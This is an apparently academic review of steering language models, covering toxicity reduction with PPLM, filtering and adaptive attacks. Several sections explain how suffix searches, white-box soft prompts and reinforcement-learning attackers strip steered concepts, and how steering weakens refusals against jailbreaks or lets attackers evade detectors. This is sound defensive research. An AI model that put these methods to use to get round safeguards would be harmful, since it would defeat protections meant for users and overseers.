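In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) repeated the test at DeepMind on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They compared PPLM with filtering, which discards toxic drafts without intervening in the model. Dathathri was one of the researchers, so unfamiliarity with PPLM is less likely to explain the weak result.

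PPLM used a linear classifier that read the language model's activations and had an F1 of 0.78 on test data. The filter used BERT, which the researchers had fine-tuned on online comments to an accuracy of 96.8%. For each text, the unsteered model generated up to four drafts. The filter returned the first draft that BERT scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring draft if none qualified. The evaluation used toxicity scores from Perspective, not from the filter's own classifier.

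| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and filter | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

These figures again give the chance of at least one toxic text in 25. On toxic prompts, this measure hides part of PPLM's effect because the unsteered figure is already close to the maximum. If all the prompts in a column were equally risky, a figure of 0.87 would mean that 7.8% of single continuations were toxic, since 1 − 0.922²⁵ is about 0.87. Converting the other figures in the same way gives rough rates for single texts:

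| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| PPLM | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Filter | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| PPLM and filter | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

By this estimate, PPLM removed about 70% of the toxic texts when there was no prompt, 50% after non-toxic prompts and 29% after toxic ones. The filter removed about 80% even after toxic prompts, with a small fraction of the computation.

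#### Why the filter did better

The filter's success fits PPLM's own experiments, where ranking worked better than gradients when the wanted text was already common. Non-toxic text is common even after a toxic prompt. If 7.8% of drafts are toxic, four drafts will all be toxic only about four times in 100,000, so there is nearly always a non-toxic one to choose.

The filter still let a toxic text through for 31% of toxic prompts. If all the prompts were equally risky, a perfect filter would have let almost no toxic texts through. So some prompts must be much harder than average, with all four drafts often toxic, or BERT and Perspective must disagree about some of the texts. PPLM makes non-toxic drafts more common on the hard prompts, which probably explains why combining it with the filter worked better than the filter alone.

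The two methods used different classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering beats gradients when both use the same one. The classifiers' scores don't show how far apart they were either, because one is an F1 score and the other is accuracy. When toxic comments are rare, a classifier that never labels anything toxic has high accuracy but an F1 of zero. Filtering with the linear classifier would have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the classifier. In practice, filtering has the advantage that it can use any classifier that reads finished text.

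Welbl and colleagues also trained new language models on web text from which they had removed the more toxic documents. The model trained on the most strictly filtered text, which kept 22% of the documents, scored 0.41 on toxic prompts. Adding the BERT filter lowered the score to 0.08, and adding PPLM as well did not change it. They used Perspective both to select the training documents and to score the output, so these scores may understate the trained models' toxicity.

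### The self-detoxification comparison

Xu and colleagues found the smallest effect. They took the 5,000 most toxic prompts from the same collection, had GPT-2 Large continue each for up to 200 tokens, and averaged Perspective's scores, scaled from 0 to 100. They repeated the test with 5,000 ordinary story prompts. Diversity here is the mean of Dist-1 and Dist-2, also out of 100.

| Method | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Diversity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, story prompts | Diversity, story prompts |
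|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 49.17 | 61.74 | 21.56 | 54.05 |
| PPLM | 46.02 | 18.83 | 18.70 | 13.20 |
| Self-detoxification | 26.09 | 80.57 | 13.97 | 82.69 |

On toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the average by 3.15 points, while the rival method lowered it by 23.08. PPLM's texts also became very repetitive. One would expect such a large loss of variety and tiny gain in the attribute if the steering was too strong or the classifier was fooled. The researchers don't report PPLM's step size or number of updates, so it is hard to tell whether the method is weak or the settings were poorly chosen.

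The rival method re-ranks the large model's ten most likely tokens with a second model trained on toxic text. The second model is a smaller GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned on 130,000 texts that GPT-2 had written after toxic prompts. At the setting used here, the large model's own preferences among the ten tokens have no effect on the ranking. This is a weakness that the table doesn't show, because the output may well be varied without being fluent, and the study has neither human ratings nor perplexity scores for it.

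Xu and colleagues also ran their method on the ten triggers from PPLM's test and got the same total as PPLM, 23 toxic passages out of 500. The two totals can't be compared closely, because they copied PPLM's figures from the original study, where volunteers judged the passages, and apparently used a classifier to judge their own. Their method doesn't edit activations, yet it countered the triggers about as well as PPLM did, which weakly supports the idea that the triggers are fragile. A proper control would use a change unrelated to toxicity.

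### Why the results differ so much

The table lists the four results for the most hostile prompts in each study.

| Model that PPLM steered | Prompts | Measure | Unsteered | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Ten optimised triggers | Share of texts that volunteers called toxic | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | Toxic web prompts | At least one toxic text, in 25 without steering and 10 with it | 0.88 | 0.49 |
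| 1.4-billion-parameter model | Toxic web prompts | At least one toxic text in 25 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | The 5,000 most toxic web prompts | Average score out of 100 | 49.17 | 46.02 |

The number of continuations alone could explain the gap between the second and third rows. With 25 continuations instead of ten, PPLM's 0.49 would have been between 0.49 and 0.81, which includes 0.76. For non-toxic prompts, the range would have been 0.17 to 0.37, which includes 0.25. Welbl and colleagues say all their figures cover 25 continuations, and the only exception they mention for PPLM is a smaller number of prompts. However, the table in the earlier study has the same description even though PPLM had only ten continuations there, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

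Gehman and colleagues changed the prompts, the judge and the measure, but kept GPT-2 medium, the toxicity classifier that PPLM's inventors had released, and the same step size, number of updates, KL weight and fusion exponent. The model, classifier and main settings therefore can't explain the gap between the first two rows.

The prompts are probably the most important of these. Toxic text that follows a trigger is an accident of the model's computation, and disturbing the computation can remove it. But when the prompt is half of an abusive sentence in ordinary English, more abuse is a sensible continuation, so the language model itself gives toxic text a high probability. PPLM's safeguards make this worse because they pull the steered probabilities back towards the original ones. The figures from the 1.4-billion-parameter model support this explanation. PPLM's estimated effect shrank from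 70% to 29% as the prompts became more toxic, although the model, classifier and settings were the same in all three columns.

The classifier may also matter, but the four studies published only one accuracy figure, the F1 of 0.78, so their classifiers' accuracy can't be compared. The effect of model size is also hard to assess, because no study steered models of different sizes under otherwise equal conditions. Unsteered models of very different sizes scored similarly on toxic prompts. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.87, about the same as GPT-2 small.

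Differences in settings best explain the last row, the only one that combines repetitive text with nearly unchanged toxicity. Its texts were up to ten times as long as those in the second row, which gave PPLM's edits more time to accumulate, and its prompts were more extreme. An average toxicity score also measures something different from the chance of a toxic text. Lowering a text's score from 0.95 to 0.60 reduces the average far more than lowering it from 0.52 to 0.48, but only the smaller change stops the text from counting as toxic.

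### Where human raters disagree with the scores

Low automatic scores can misrepresent how much toxicity is left. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts from every version of their model. On average, the human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so detoxification reduced toxicity as people perceive it. The raters also found almost no difference from the standard model in how comprehensible, grammatical and consistent the texts were.

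Perspective's scores became unreliable for the texts it rated most toxic, those above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people considered most of these texts harmless. The disagreement between people and Perspective grew as the researchers detoxified more strongly or combined several methods. They report this pattern across their methods, not for PPLM specifically.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose 80 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the scorer flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It flags about 90 texts, 80% of them correctly. If detoxification reduces the number of toxic texts to 10, the scorer flags about 29, only 31% of them correctly. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of about three, while the true rate has fallen by a factor of eight. False alarms can therefore hide progress and exaggerate the remaining toxicity. Once most flags are false alarms, a method can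 also lower the score by avoiding harmless words that trigger them.

One such word is "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the texts from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data that scored above 0.5. The raters didn't always agree with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Losing text about marginalised groups

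If a toxicity classifier reacts to the names of minority groups, steering or filtering with it will also reduce harmless text about them. Welbl and colleagues measured this mainly on the models they had trained on filtered data. They compared how well these models and the standard model predicted existing texts, measured by loss, the average negative log-probability per token. Filtering the training data raised the loss for every group, but more for texts about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The standard model had predicted texts about actors and actresses almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. It had predicted texts about Hispanic Americans better than texts about European Americans, but filtering raised the loss more for texts about Hispanic Americans than for those about any other ethnic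 group.

They also checked a filter that picks the best of several drafts. The loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between groups. But this measure can't reveal much about a filter. If it accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss for a text of n tokens can't rise by more than

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about women would have ε = 0.01 and would raise the loss on 100-token texts by at most 0.046. So the small increase isn't evidence that the filter treats groups equally. The researchers expect similar problems with PPLM but didn't measure its effect on coverage.

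Xu and colleagues looked for words that refer to minority groups. After toxic prompts, the rate was 0.151% for GPT-2 Large, 0.048% with PPLM and 0.082% with their own method. After story prompts, the rates were 0.030%, 0.000% and 0.014%, in the same order. They describe these as shares of texts that contain such a word, but with 5,000 texts a share can only be a multiple of 0.02%, so the unit must be something else. PPLM's drop of about two thirds after toxic prompts may have less to do with minority groups than it seems, because its texts were so repetitive that they probably contained fewer uncommon words of every kind.

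## Attackers who adapt to the steering

In the four detoxification studies, nobody revised a prompt after it failed against the steered model. Real attackers read the reply, change the wording and try again, so steering has to withstand the best prompt they find this way.

### What the attacker sees and controls

An attacker using a chat service usually sees only the model's replies, but can still test thousands of prompts and keep the ones that work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see its internals, compute gradients to improve an attack, feed the model input vectors that don't correspond to any words, and edit its activations. They can also switch the steering off, so testing with this much access is mainly useful for finding weaknesses that a text-only attacker might reach with more effort.

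Other attackers supply some of the data that the developer uses to build the steering vector or classifier, without touching the running model. Researchers reported in June 2026 that tampered steering data can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Why a fixed attack is an easy test

Suppose each prompt has a score for how strongly it pulls the model towards harmful text, and the model writes such text whenever the score is above 0. Steering subtracts 1 from every score. An attacker who worked on the unsteered model stopped at a prompt that scored 0.5, because that was enough. With steering, that prompt scores −0.5 and fails. A test made up of such prompts would show an attack success rate of zero, even though a prompt that scored 1.5 before steering would still work. An attacker who optimises against the steered model keeps searching until they find a prompt with an unsteered score above 1.

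The chance of a successful attack depends on the number of attempts too. If one prompt in a thousand gets past the steering, a fixed test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of finding none of them, while an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Attackers who learn from their failures need fewer attempts. A failed adaptive attack is therefore better evidence of robustness than a failed fixed one, but only against that attacker's method and number of attempts.

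### Removing a steered concept through the prompt

Castillo and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on steered models with about 3 billion parameters. They steered each model towards 50 AxBench concepts, one at a time. The attacker added a suffix to ten ordinary requests, aiming to remove the concept from the replies while keeping them fluent. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the concept's presence in each reply from 0 to 2. Replies from unsteered models scored about 0.28.

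They steered existing models with a prompt instruction, fine-tuning, an average-difference vector or a linear classifier's weight vector. Their own model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate control channel, which they set from example texts or a one-sentence description of the concept. They attacked every method at the strength that best balanced expression of the concept with fluency.

In the suffix search, a language model that saw only the replies proposed up to eight suffixes per concept. In the white-box test, the attacker used the model's gradients to optimise a soft prompt of four vectors. The table gives the concept score before and after the suffix search, and the share that each method kept under both attacks.

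| Model and steering method | Before | After suffix search | Kept, suffix search | Kept, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.51 | 54% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, average-difference vector | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, linear classifier's vector | 0.35 | 0.20 | 58% | 102% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 34% |
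| SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.52 | 58% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, average-difference vector | 0.55 | 0.41 | 75% | 54% |
| SmolLM3-3B, linear classifier's vector | 0.41 | 0.28 | 69% | 82% |
| Mancelle-3B, channel set from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, channel set from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 81% |

The figures of 26% and 19% for prompting understate the damage, because even an unsteered model scores about 0.28. On Qwen, the instruction raised the score 0.95 above the unsteered level, but only 0.03 of that gain remained after the attack. On SmolLM3, the score ended slightly below the unsteered level. With the control channel set from examples, Mancelle-3B's gain fell from 1.06 to 0.96.

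The linear classifier's vector had almost no effect even before the attack, so its percentages are weak evidence about robustness. The results for the average-difference vector are more informative. On Qwen, it kept about three quarters of its gain under the suffix search, far more than the instruction did. However, it started from a lower concept score, and even before the attack its replies scored only 0.85 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.57 for prompting.

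Castillo and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, again from replies alone. They counted a concept as steered if it scored at least 1 in reasonably fluent text, and as broken if the attack lowered its score by at least 0.5 without a large loss of fluency. The attacker broke 37 of the 39 concepts steered by prompting on Qwen and 36 of 38 on SmolLM3. It broke fewer of those steered with the average-difference vector, 6 of 12 on Qwen and 3 of 10 on SmolLM3. On Mancelle-3B, it broke 2 of 37 when the channel was set from examples and 1 of 33 when it was set from a description.

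The researchers describe the white-box test as an upper bound for text attacks, but the results for prompting contradict this. On Qwen, prompting kept 45% of its score under the white-box attack and only 26% under the suffix search. The white-box attacker optimised four vectors on one set of requests and then attacked another, while the suffix search worked directly on the ten test requests. More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, so a defence needs testing against several kinds of attack.

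The automatic ratings are also imprecise. On 150 replies, the judge (GPT-5.6 Luna) gave the same concept score as human annotators 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 54% of the time. The ratings are precise enough to detect the large differences between prompting and the control channel, but not small ones.

### Instructions and data in one input

Castillo and colleagues trace the weakness of prompting to the fact that ordinary models receive instructions and data through the same input, so hostile text can shift what the model infers, as in the earlier example of Wikipedia and Reddit. For a feature f that may be present or absent in the continuation,

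p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

where the sum covers both cases. Suppose the steering instruction asks for text about sailing, and the word "boat" has a probability of 0.1 in such text and 0.001 otherwise. If the instruction makes the model 90% sure that it should write about sailing, "boat" has a probability of 0.090. An attacker's suffix that lowers this belief to 10% cuts the probability to 0.011. A model that receives f separately doesn't have to infer it, so the factor p(f | text) drops out. The text can still affect the other factor.

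Mancelle-3B has an encoder that reads only control features and a decoder that writes the text. Every layer of the decoder can read the encoder's output, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the prompt can't change how the encoder represents the controls. During pretraining, the encoder received features of the segment the decoder was about to predict. The researchers also cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces to unrelated ones. This made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next, which encouraged the model to rely on the controls.

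The separation is incomplete when the model writes, because Mancelle-3B predicts the features of its next segment from the text so far, and steering blends these predictions with the wanted features. An attacker's text can therefore influence the channel indirectly. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning could use this route but still broke very few concepts.

#### How well the evidence supports this cause

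Mancelle-3B differs from Qwen and SmolLM3 in its training data as well as its design. To separate the effects of the two, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the 361,018 steered conversations from Mancelle-3B's own training, with the concept written in the prompt. This model kept 85% of its score under the suffix search, ending at 1.41, higher than Mancelle-3B's 1.23. Training on steered conversations was therefore enough to make the model resist that attack without a separate channel.

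The two models differed more under the other attacks. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 21 of Pythia's 47 steered concepts, and the white-box attack left it with 33% of its score. A second version of Pythia, which received a list of attributes in its prompt instead of an instruction, kept 73% of its score under the suffix search and 36% under the white-box attack. These results favour the separate channel, though Pythia's pretraining also differed from Mancelle-3B's.

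To control for pretraining, the researchers trained a smaller, 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and a 399-million-parameter model without the channel on the same data with the same recipe. After each attack, the small Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with its channel set from examples, while the best method on the other model scored at most 0.83. But no method on that other model had scored above 0.91 before the attacks, so the two models kept similar shares of their original scores. The comparison shows that the channel makes steering much stronger, but not that equally strong steering would be easier to remove without a channel.

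#### Attacks that get around the channel

The white-box figure of 81% depends on what the attacker could change. In Mancelle-3B, each input token supplies one ordinary input vector and 14 more that go directly to different layers. The competing models have no such extra inputs, so in the main test the attacker could choose only the ordinary vector, and the other 14 were derived from it. When the attacker could choose all 15, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, or 28% of its original value.

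Someone who can only type text can't carry out this attack. More than a third of the numbers in the extra vectors lay outside the range that any real token produces. In the restricted test, running the attack four times as long didn't lower the score further, so stopping too early doesn't explain the 81%.

Editing the activations directly also weakened the control channel. The researchers subtracted the concept's average-difference direction from the activations and measured how much of the concept they could remove while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. They removed 39% of the concept score on Mancelle-3B when the channel was set from examples, but only 10% to 16% on the other models when the concept was prompted. Prompting was the weakest method against hostile text and one of the strongest against this attack, so a ranking of defences holds only for the kind of attacker tested.

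### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Steering can also make a model less safe unintentionally. Assistants trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a request for help with a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to reduce these mistaken refusals and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests.

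The comparison covered five methods, each built from 256 examples. One used a linear classifier's weight vector as a fixed steering vector. In the main experiment, the examples included harmful requests with refusals, to preserve the model's tendency to refuse such requests. The test for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, combined 25 collected jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, classified the replies.

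The table shows results for the linear classifier's vector. The first two columns give the percentage-point change in how often the model answered harmless requests from two collections.

| Model | PHTest | ORBench | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +10 | +32 | 97% to 87% | 55% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | +38 | 88% to 85% | 60% to 46% |
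| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | +25 | 95% to 87% | 92% to 84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +11 | +15 | 92% to 96% | 60% to 48% |

On three of the four models, the linear classifier's vector had the highest gain on PHTest or came within 3 points of it. It also reduced safety under jailbreaks on all four, by 30, 14, 8 and 12 points. On Qwen, a test with plain harmful requests would have shown almost no loss of safety. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, so the problem wasn't specific to linear classifiers. Goyal and Daumé report drops of 35% to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B, measured relative to the starting value of 55% rather than in percentage points.

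Their explanation is that a jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request look more like those of a harmless one. They saw this when they plotted activations from one layer of Qwen in two dimensions. A constructed example shows why it matters. Suppose the model refuses whenever a refusal score is above 0, and steering subtracts 1:

| Request | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
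| Harmful | 3.0, refuses | 2.0, refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.8, refuses | −0.2, answers |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 0.5, refuses | −0.5, answers |

Steering corrects the mistaken refusal of the harmless request and leaves the plain harmful request well above the refusal threshold. The jailbroken request was only just above the threshold, so the model now answers it. Changing the steering strength can't fix this example, because any shift large enough to make the model answer the harmless request also makes it answer the jailbroken one.

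Steering models to trust the documents in their prompts produced a similar pattern. The steered models made better use of relevant information, but irrelevant passages also misled them more often. A method can therefore work as intended and still make the model easier to manipulate.

#### Steering unrelated behaviours

Steering can affect refusals even when it targets something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used average-difference vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

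Without a jailbreak template, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With one, steering towards some behaviours raised it by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were an increase of 57 and a decrease of 50. Some changes were large even without a template. For example, steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate from 4% to 42% without a template, and to 80% with one.

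The effect of steering on attack success was hard to guess from a behaviour's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less so. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced successful attacks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, so a lower success rate isn't always an improvement.

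Li and colleagues found that a better predictor was the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. Steering against it made attacks more successful, and steering along it made them less successful. In five of the six models, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in effect under one of the templates. In the 32-billion-parameter model, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with an increase of about 19 points in attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest model showed no such relationship, and its published p-value implies that the analysis used only about nine vectors per model.

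Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in most tests, so the overlap does not seem to cause the whole effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part. The overlap is a useful warning sign, but removing it only partly restores the original safety.

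### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stronger steering can make a model refuse more attacks, but it also makes ordinary answers worse. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with KL-then-steer, which trains the model before steering is used against attacks. The training adds random steering vectors while the model handles ordinary requests, and penalises the KL divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. The model learns to write normally despite the vectors. Jailbreak prompts look different from the training requests, so steering should still change the model's responses to them.

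The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with ten jailbreak formats and a stronger fixed attack. They measured the quality of ordinary conversation with MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Stronger attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
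| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuned to be harmless | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Both kinds of training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the trained model matched the jailbreak resistance that the original needed 0.75 to reach, and it lost only 0.1 points of conversational quality, compared with almost 1.9 for the original. But against the stronger attack, the trained model was hardly better than the unsteered model. Fine-tuning for harmlessness helped more than steering, and adding KL-then-steer and light steering to the fine-tuning lowered jailbreak success by less than another point.

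Stickland and colleagues write that their best combination prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks, but their published attack success rates fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, a 33% reduction. Fine-tuning alone achieves most of that reduction. The method also requires changing the model's weights through training, which makes it less convenient than steering alone.

The training rewards the model for ignoring steering on ordinary requests, so an adaptive attacker might also escape the steering by writing a harmful request that the model processes as ordinary. Stickland and colleagues used only fixed attacks and didn't test for this.

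### Steering only when a detector calls for it

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering the model only when a detector flagged the prompt. One detector was a logistic classifier trained on layer 20 activations from 7,500 prompts. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate model with 8 billion parameters. The logistic classifier adds almost no computation, but it wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench requests. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of them, but it roughly doubles the memory needed.

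On the robustness test, the two detectors flagged 67% and 70% of the prompts. Some of the unflagged prompts were not clearly harmful, so these figures understate the detectors' accuracy. Compared with steering every prompt, steering only the flagged ones made the model slightly less robust and much better at ordinary conversation. The original model with Llama Guard 2 as its detector did about as well as the KL-then-steer model with no detector, and it needed no retraining.

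When the detector misses an attack, the model is not steered. Suppose steering lowers attack success from 20.3% to 17.6%, and the detector flags 70% of attacks at random. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 17.6% + 0.3 × 20.3%, or 18.4%. An attacker who learns to always evade the detector succeeds 20.3% of the time. Stickland and colleagues leave the detector's resistance to such attacks for future work.

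A detector that reads activations may also have trouble with the overlap that Goyal and Daumé observed. If jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, they could weaken both the detector and the refusal. A separate model that reads the text doesn't share those activations, although it can make its own mistakes. Output filtering, which did better than PPLM after toxic prompts, checks the reply instead, so a disguised request matters less as long as the filter recognises the harmful answer.

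### The price of a separate channel

Mancelle-3B has the strongest evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks, but it also requires the most resources. Its channel can't be added to a finished model, so Castillo and colleagues had to train from scratch, with an encoder as deep and wide as the decoder, and label all the training text with features. Labelling took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget because they labelled the data once and trained on it for almost ten rounds. For an equally long run without repeated data, they estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

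The resulting model also writes worse than the models it competes with. Its fluency score was 0.97 at full steering strength, against 1.57 for Qwen with an instruction in the prompt, and it answered 35% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 57%. Qwen was trained on far more text, so the channel doesn't account for the whole gap. Pythia, which is closer in size and training, had a fluency score of 1.08 after training on the same steered conversations, and scored 38.6% on MMLU before that training.

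### What carries over to gradient steering

Goyal and Daumé's results apply most directly to the simplest form of gradient steering, which amounts to adding a linear classifier's weight vector. Adding such a vector weakened refusals in all four of their models. Anyone who steers this way, even towards a harmless attribute, has reason to repeat the jailbreak tests with steering on.

The robustness figures from Castillo and colleagues apply less well to steering with classifier gradients. Their linear classifier's vector barely steered the model, so an attacker had little to undo, and their stronger average-difference vectors didn't come from a classifier.

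Unlike all of these, PPLM recomputes its gradient for every token. This could help against a hostile prompt because the steering direction adjusts to the text so far, but it also lets the attacker influence that direction. If the prompt leads to toxic text that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless, the gradient gives no useful direction away from it. Steering can also reach states that fool the classifier in this way without an attacker.

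If the gradient is not scaled, the steering steps shrink as the classifier becomes confident, so an attacker who fools it into high confidence would nearly switch the steering off. Normalising the steps prevents this, but it also steers ordinary text unnecessarily.

A weak classifier probably makes such attacks easier. When its direction is imprecise, the attacker can raise the classifier's score by changing many irrelevant features while leaving the attribute unchanged. This argument is geometric, and none of the studies of gradient steering described so far, from PPLM to DIAL, tests it against prompts optimised on the steered model. PPLM's trigger test used a fixed attack, and the studies of jailbreaks and refusals used fixed steering vectors.

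Computing time may be one reason for this gap. Training the attacker of Castillo and colleagues takes 3,200 replies per concept. At about 0.7 seconds per token, the speed Gehman and colleagues measured for PPLM, replies of 128 tokens would take 80 hours per concept on one GPU, or more than five months for 50 concepts. K-Steering adds very little computation, so this obstacle doesn't apply to it.
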